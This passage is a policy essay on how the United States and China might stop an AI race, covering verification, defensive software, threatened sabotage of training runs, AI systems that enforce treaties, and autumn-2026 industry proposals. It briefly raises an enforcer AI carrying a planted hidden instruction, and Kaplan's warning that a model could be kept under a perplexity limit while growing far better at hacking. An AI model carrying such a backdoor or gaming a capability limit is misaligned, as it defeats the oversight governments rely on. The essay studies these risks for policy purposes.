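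Faster detection can at first make stopping less likely. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that each want to stop, but only if the other stops. If detection is fast, a firm loses little by waiting for its rival to stop first, so both may keep racing. Stopping becomes self-enforcing only when detection is very fast. If the firms trust each other too little, they race until disaster strikes, however good the monitoring is. Fudenberg and Koh note that the model may also apply to states, which suggests that the United States and China should agree on a date to stop together.

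China would have to declare its large data centres and the chips in them, including any it had obtained despite American controls, and accept inspectors or sealed monitoring devices inside. The United States would have to let China inspect leading American AI companies in the same way. A government that fears for its trade secrets would find this hard to accept, but structured transparency, which lets inspectors check specific facts without seeing other sensitive information, would make it easier.

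### Defences that both sides can check

A shift to defence reduces what a country loses if its rival cheats. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the loser of the race gets nothing. Suppose instead that good defences let it keep 30 per cent of the value of winning. With evenly matched states and *C* at 2.5, the confidence each needs before it will pause then falls from 61 to 31 per cent. If Emery-Xu and colleagues are right, defences that make a small lead less decisive should also reduce the temptation to cut corners on safety.

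Software is the easiest place to start. Programmers can sometimes write a mathematical proof that a piece of code is free of certain kinds of flaw, and a computer can check the proof. If AI made such proofs easy to produce, the United States could publish secure software for power stations, and China could check it and use it without trusting the Americans.

Nuclear forces need a different approach, because each country wants proof that its submarines will survive but can't show a rival where they are. Rivals could instead limit the ships, aircraft and seabed sensors that hunt submarines, since this equipment is easier to check than software. They would also have to limit missile defences, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1972.

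This remedy requires less trust from China than the others do. Chinese leaders could protect their own networks and missiles first and decide about pausing later. However, better defences don't prevent anyone from losing control of an AI, and a government that felt safe from its rival might delay an agreement. The defences also have to be ready before one side gains a decisive lead. The companies that could build them may work on their next model instead unless governments direct AI towards defence.

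### Threatening sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that countries should deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival rushing to build superintelligence could begin with covert cyberattacks on the training run and, if those failed, bomb the data centres. To keep sabotage from growing into a wider war, they recommend that countries make their red lines clear and build large data centres far from cities.

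If a threat of sabotage worked, a country that had stopped racing could still prevent its rival from winning, so it would lose less if the rival cheated. The rival would also be less likely to cheat, because it would expect to be stopped. By Gan's figures, sabotage would have to succeed only about a third of the time to remove the gain from cheating, assuming a country whose cheating failed would face nothing worse than a return to open racing.

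But the threat must also be believable. In Gan's model, a country that waits while its rival pulls ahead gets 0.6, and one that resumes racing gets 1.0, so it resumes. Bombing is riskier. Suppose a strike would bring the race back to level terms but had a 10 per cent chance of starting a war worth −10. The strike would be worth 0.9 × 1.0 − 0.1 × 10, or −0.1. That is less than the 0.6 from waiting, so the government would rather wait, and its rival, knowing this, would not believe a threat to bomb.

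Rendall and colleagues cite several critics, including Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, and Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who titled their reply *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weak. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas a bid for superintelligence may look like any other large training run. A saboteur also has to act before anyone knows that the bid will succeed, and a damaged training run can restart from a saved copy. A country that expects sabotage will scatter and hide its data centres, making a pause harder for inspectors to verify.

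Rendall and colleagues also cite the RAND study of preventive attack, which judged the chance of war low in absolute terms. That weakens any plan that relies on the threat of attack. Katzke and Futerman think an attack is more likely, because a government that saw a rival's superintelligence as a threat to its existence might gamble on a limited strike. If they are right, the threat is believable, but a false alarm could start a war.

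China would need reliable spies in American AI companies and the means to disrupt their work, and it might have both. It would also have to leave its own data centres open to American attack, which no government is likely to agree to in writing. Cyberattacks that only delay a project seem the most believable part of the plan. They could give the two countries more time to reach an agreement, but they could hardly replace one.

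### AI systems that enforce promises

Rival great powers have never had an enforcer that both would trust with enough force to restrain them. An AI system might one day fill that role. Two governments could train it together, write its rules, and give it control of enough weapons or computing power to punish whoever broke those rules.

An AI that enforces agreements could address the commitment problem directly. In Fearon's example of two countries dividing a prize, B attacks because nothing stops A from taking back its generous offer once A is stronger. If an AI could hold A to its promise, B could wait safely and both countries would avoid the war. The other remedies mostly help a government learn what its rival is doing now, while an AI enforcer could also guarantee that the rival will still keep its promise in twenty years.

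States have given up power to a common authority before. The American states handed control of war and peace to a federal government, and the members of the European Union gave up part of their sovereignty. But none of them had to hand its nuclear weapons to an institution it shared with an enemy.

The obvious objection to an AI enforcer is that governments would have to trust it. Engineers can't yet reliably predict how a model will behave from its numerical settings. A country that helped train the enforcer might plant a hidden instruction in it, and the enforcer might also go wrong without sabotage. If governments knew how to build an AI they could safely trust with weapons, they would already have solved much of the control problem that gives them a shared reason to stop. The solution might therefore arrive after one country had won the race.

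Supporters can reply that the enforcer only has to be safer than the alternative, and a government facing defeat within months might accept considerable risk. This argument is stronger for an AI that inspects than for one that controls weapons. An AI inspector that could read secret logs and report only violations would put structured transparency into practice, and people could still overrule its mistakes.

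China would have to accept that the agreement would last. An enforcer that never weakened would preserve the balance of power from the day it started. If the United States were ahead then, China might ask for a larger share or refuse to sign. Leaders in both countries could also make their own power over their citizens permanent.

### The proposals of autumn 2026

None of the main proposals from American AI leaders in autumn 2026 goes that far. Amodei's plan begins in the United States. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* lists what he wants Congress to require:

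- Companies would assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally.
- Independent experts would test models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
- Outside evaluators would work inside companies with access like an employee's.
- A powerful new model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before helping to build its successor.
- Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before going further.

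Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on its most advanced new models, and it has put off training its next one by at least six weeks. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei called this delay very substantial, because American laboratories are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. By that estimate, two to six waiting periods would use up the American lead if China didn't wait and each period delayed American research by its full length. The actual delay should be shorter, because people and older models could continue the research during the wait.

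Rules that make one country safer can make the world less safe. In Gan's simulation, making the leader wait before using new models for research lowers the leader's own risk of catastrophe but raises the world's risk if the follower keeps racing. The delay slows the leader late in the race, which can let the follower catch up when its AI is very capable but less carefully made. This result depends on Gan's assumption that the follower learns about safety only half as fast as the leader.

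The legislation would ask nothing of China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes Amodei's larger plan from September, in which companies first admit evaluators, and democracies then coordinate and only afterwards seek agreement with authoritarian states. He would also keep advanced chips from China and stop its companies from copying American models. Beijing would therefore have to cooperate on safety while accepting that it would stay behind. The evaluators are the most useful part of the plan for a later agreement. If Chinese companies admitted them too, both governments would have people who knew how to verify a slowdown, though neither would rely only on the word of the other's experts.

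On 30 November 2026, the day Amodei published his second essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to The Next Web, they suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the metric.

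A common limit might appeal to Beijing more than a freeze would. If the United States is ahead, its companies reach the limit first, and China can catch up while they wait. Washington would dislike the limit for the same reason. An agreement between equals is also harder to police. Gan finds that a follower with as much computing power as the leader could make up a six-month gap in 4.4 months instead of 12.

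A limit also needs a measure that nobody can easily cheat. Perplexity is a single number, so a sealed computer could test a model on secret passages of text and reveal only the score. However, in Anthropic's published reply of 4 December, co-founder Jared Kaplan argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that the limit would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. A country could then keep its model's score under the limit while making the model much better at hacking or research. Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on the measure, so the two companies disagree more about how to measure limits than about having them. Under either version, China would have to let outsiders test its best unreleased models.

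Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further, with a bill to ban superintelligence. Amodei rejects even a pause as infeasible and undesirable, because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Unless China adopted a matching ban, an American ban would leave the United States more exposed than any of the other proposals would. The models above suggest that a unilateral ban would make sense only if American leaders thought a catastrophe would be far worse than defeat.

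### The case for keeping a lead

Those who would rather stay ahead argue that a lead gives them time for safety work without having to trust China. Amodei told ChinaTalk that if the US and China were evenly matched, both would have good reason to keep pushing ahead because the technology has so much economic and military value. A country that is well ahead has time to stop and test. Likewise, in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader whose rival can see its ability takes more precautions the further ahead it is.

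Anthropic bases its case for a democratic lead on computing power, which it calls the most important ingredient of advanced AI. Chhabra (2025) told the US Senate on the company's behalf that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that safety laws would add only 1 or 2 per cent to the cost of training, which would reduce a tenfold American advantage in computing power to about 9.8-fold. That is a good argument for ordinary safety rules, but it doesn't apply to a pause, which would delay development rather than make it slightly more expensive.

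Gan's simulation partly supports this case. In its scenario, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80 per cent when both countries race, 29 per cent when only the leader pauses for 12 months, and 27 per cent when both pause. So a country with a large enough lead could gain most of the safety of a joint pause without an agreement. But the pause would use up its whole lead, and the result assumes that the first country to finish also removes the danger from its rival's AI.

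A large American lead could also make China less willing to stop, like the laggard in the calculation where *C* is 2.5. According to a summary by Emery-Xu and colleagues, *Safety Not Guaranteed* found that a larger gap between leader and laggard makes disaster more likely when the two are bitter enemies and less likely when they are not. A laggard that expects to be crushed has little to lose by using a dangerous technology before it is ready. A large American lead would therefore be safest if China believed it could live with losing, which again depends on China's defences.

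Trying to stay ahead can also speed up everyone else. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi objects that Anthropic, in trying to lead by example on safety, is also racing to superintelligence and encouraging its competitors to do the same. Governments can also push each other to go faster, because a rival may notice how fast a government is moving and ignore its precautions.

The recommendations of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, include extending the American lead, developing verification technology and keeping open the option of international cooperation (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 468*). Verification would make the other two aims safer. But the usual way to extend the lead is to restrict chips, and China has already threatened countermeasures against the latest restrictions. The United States may have to decide how much of its lead it would give up in return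 for inspections.
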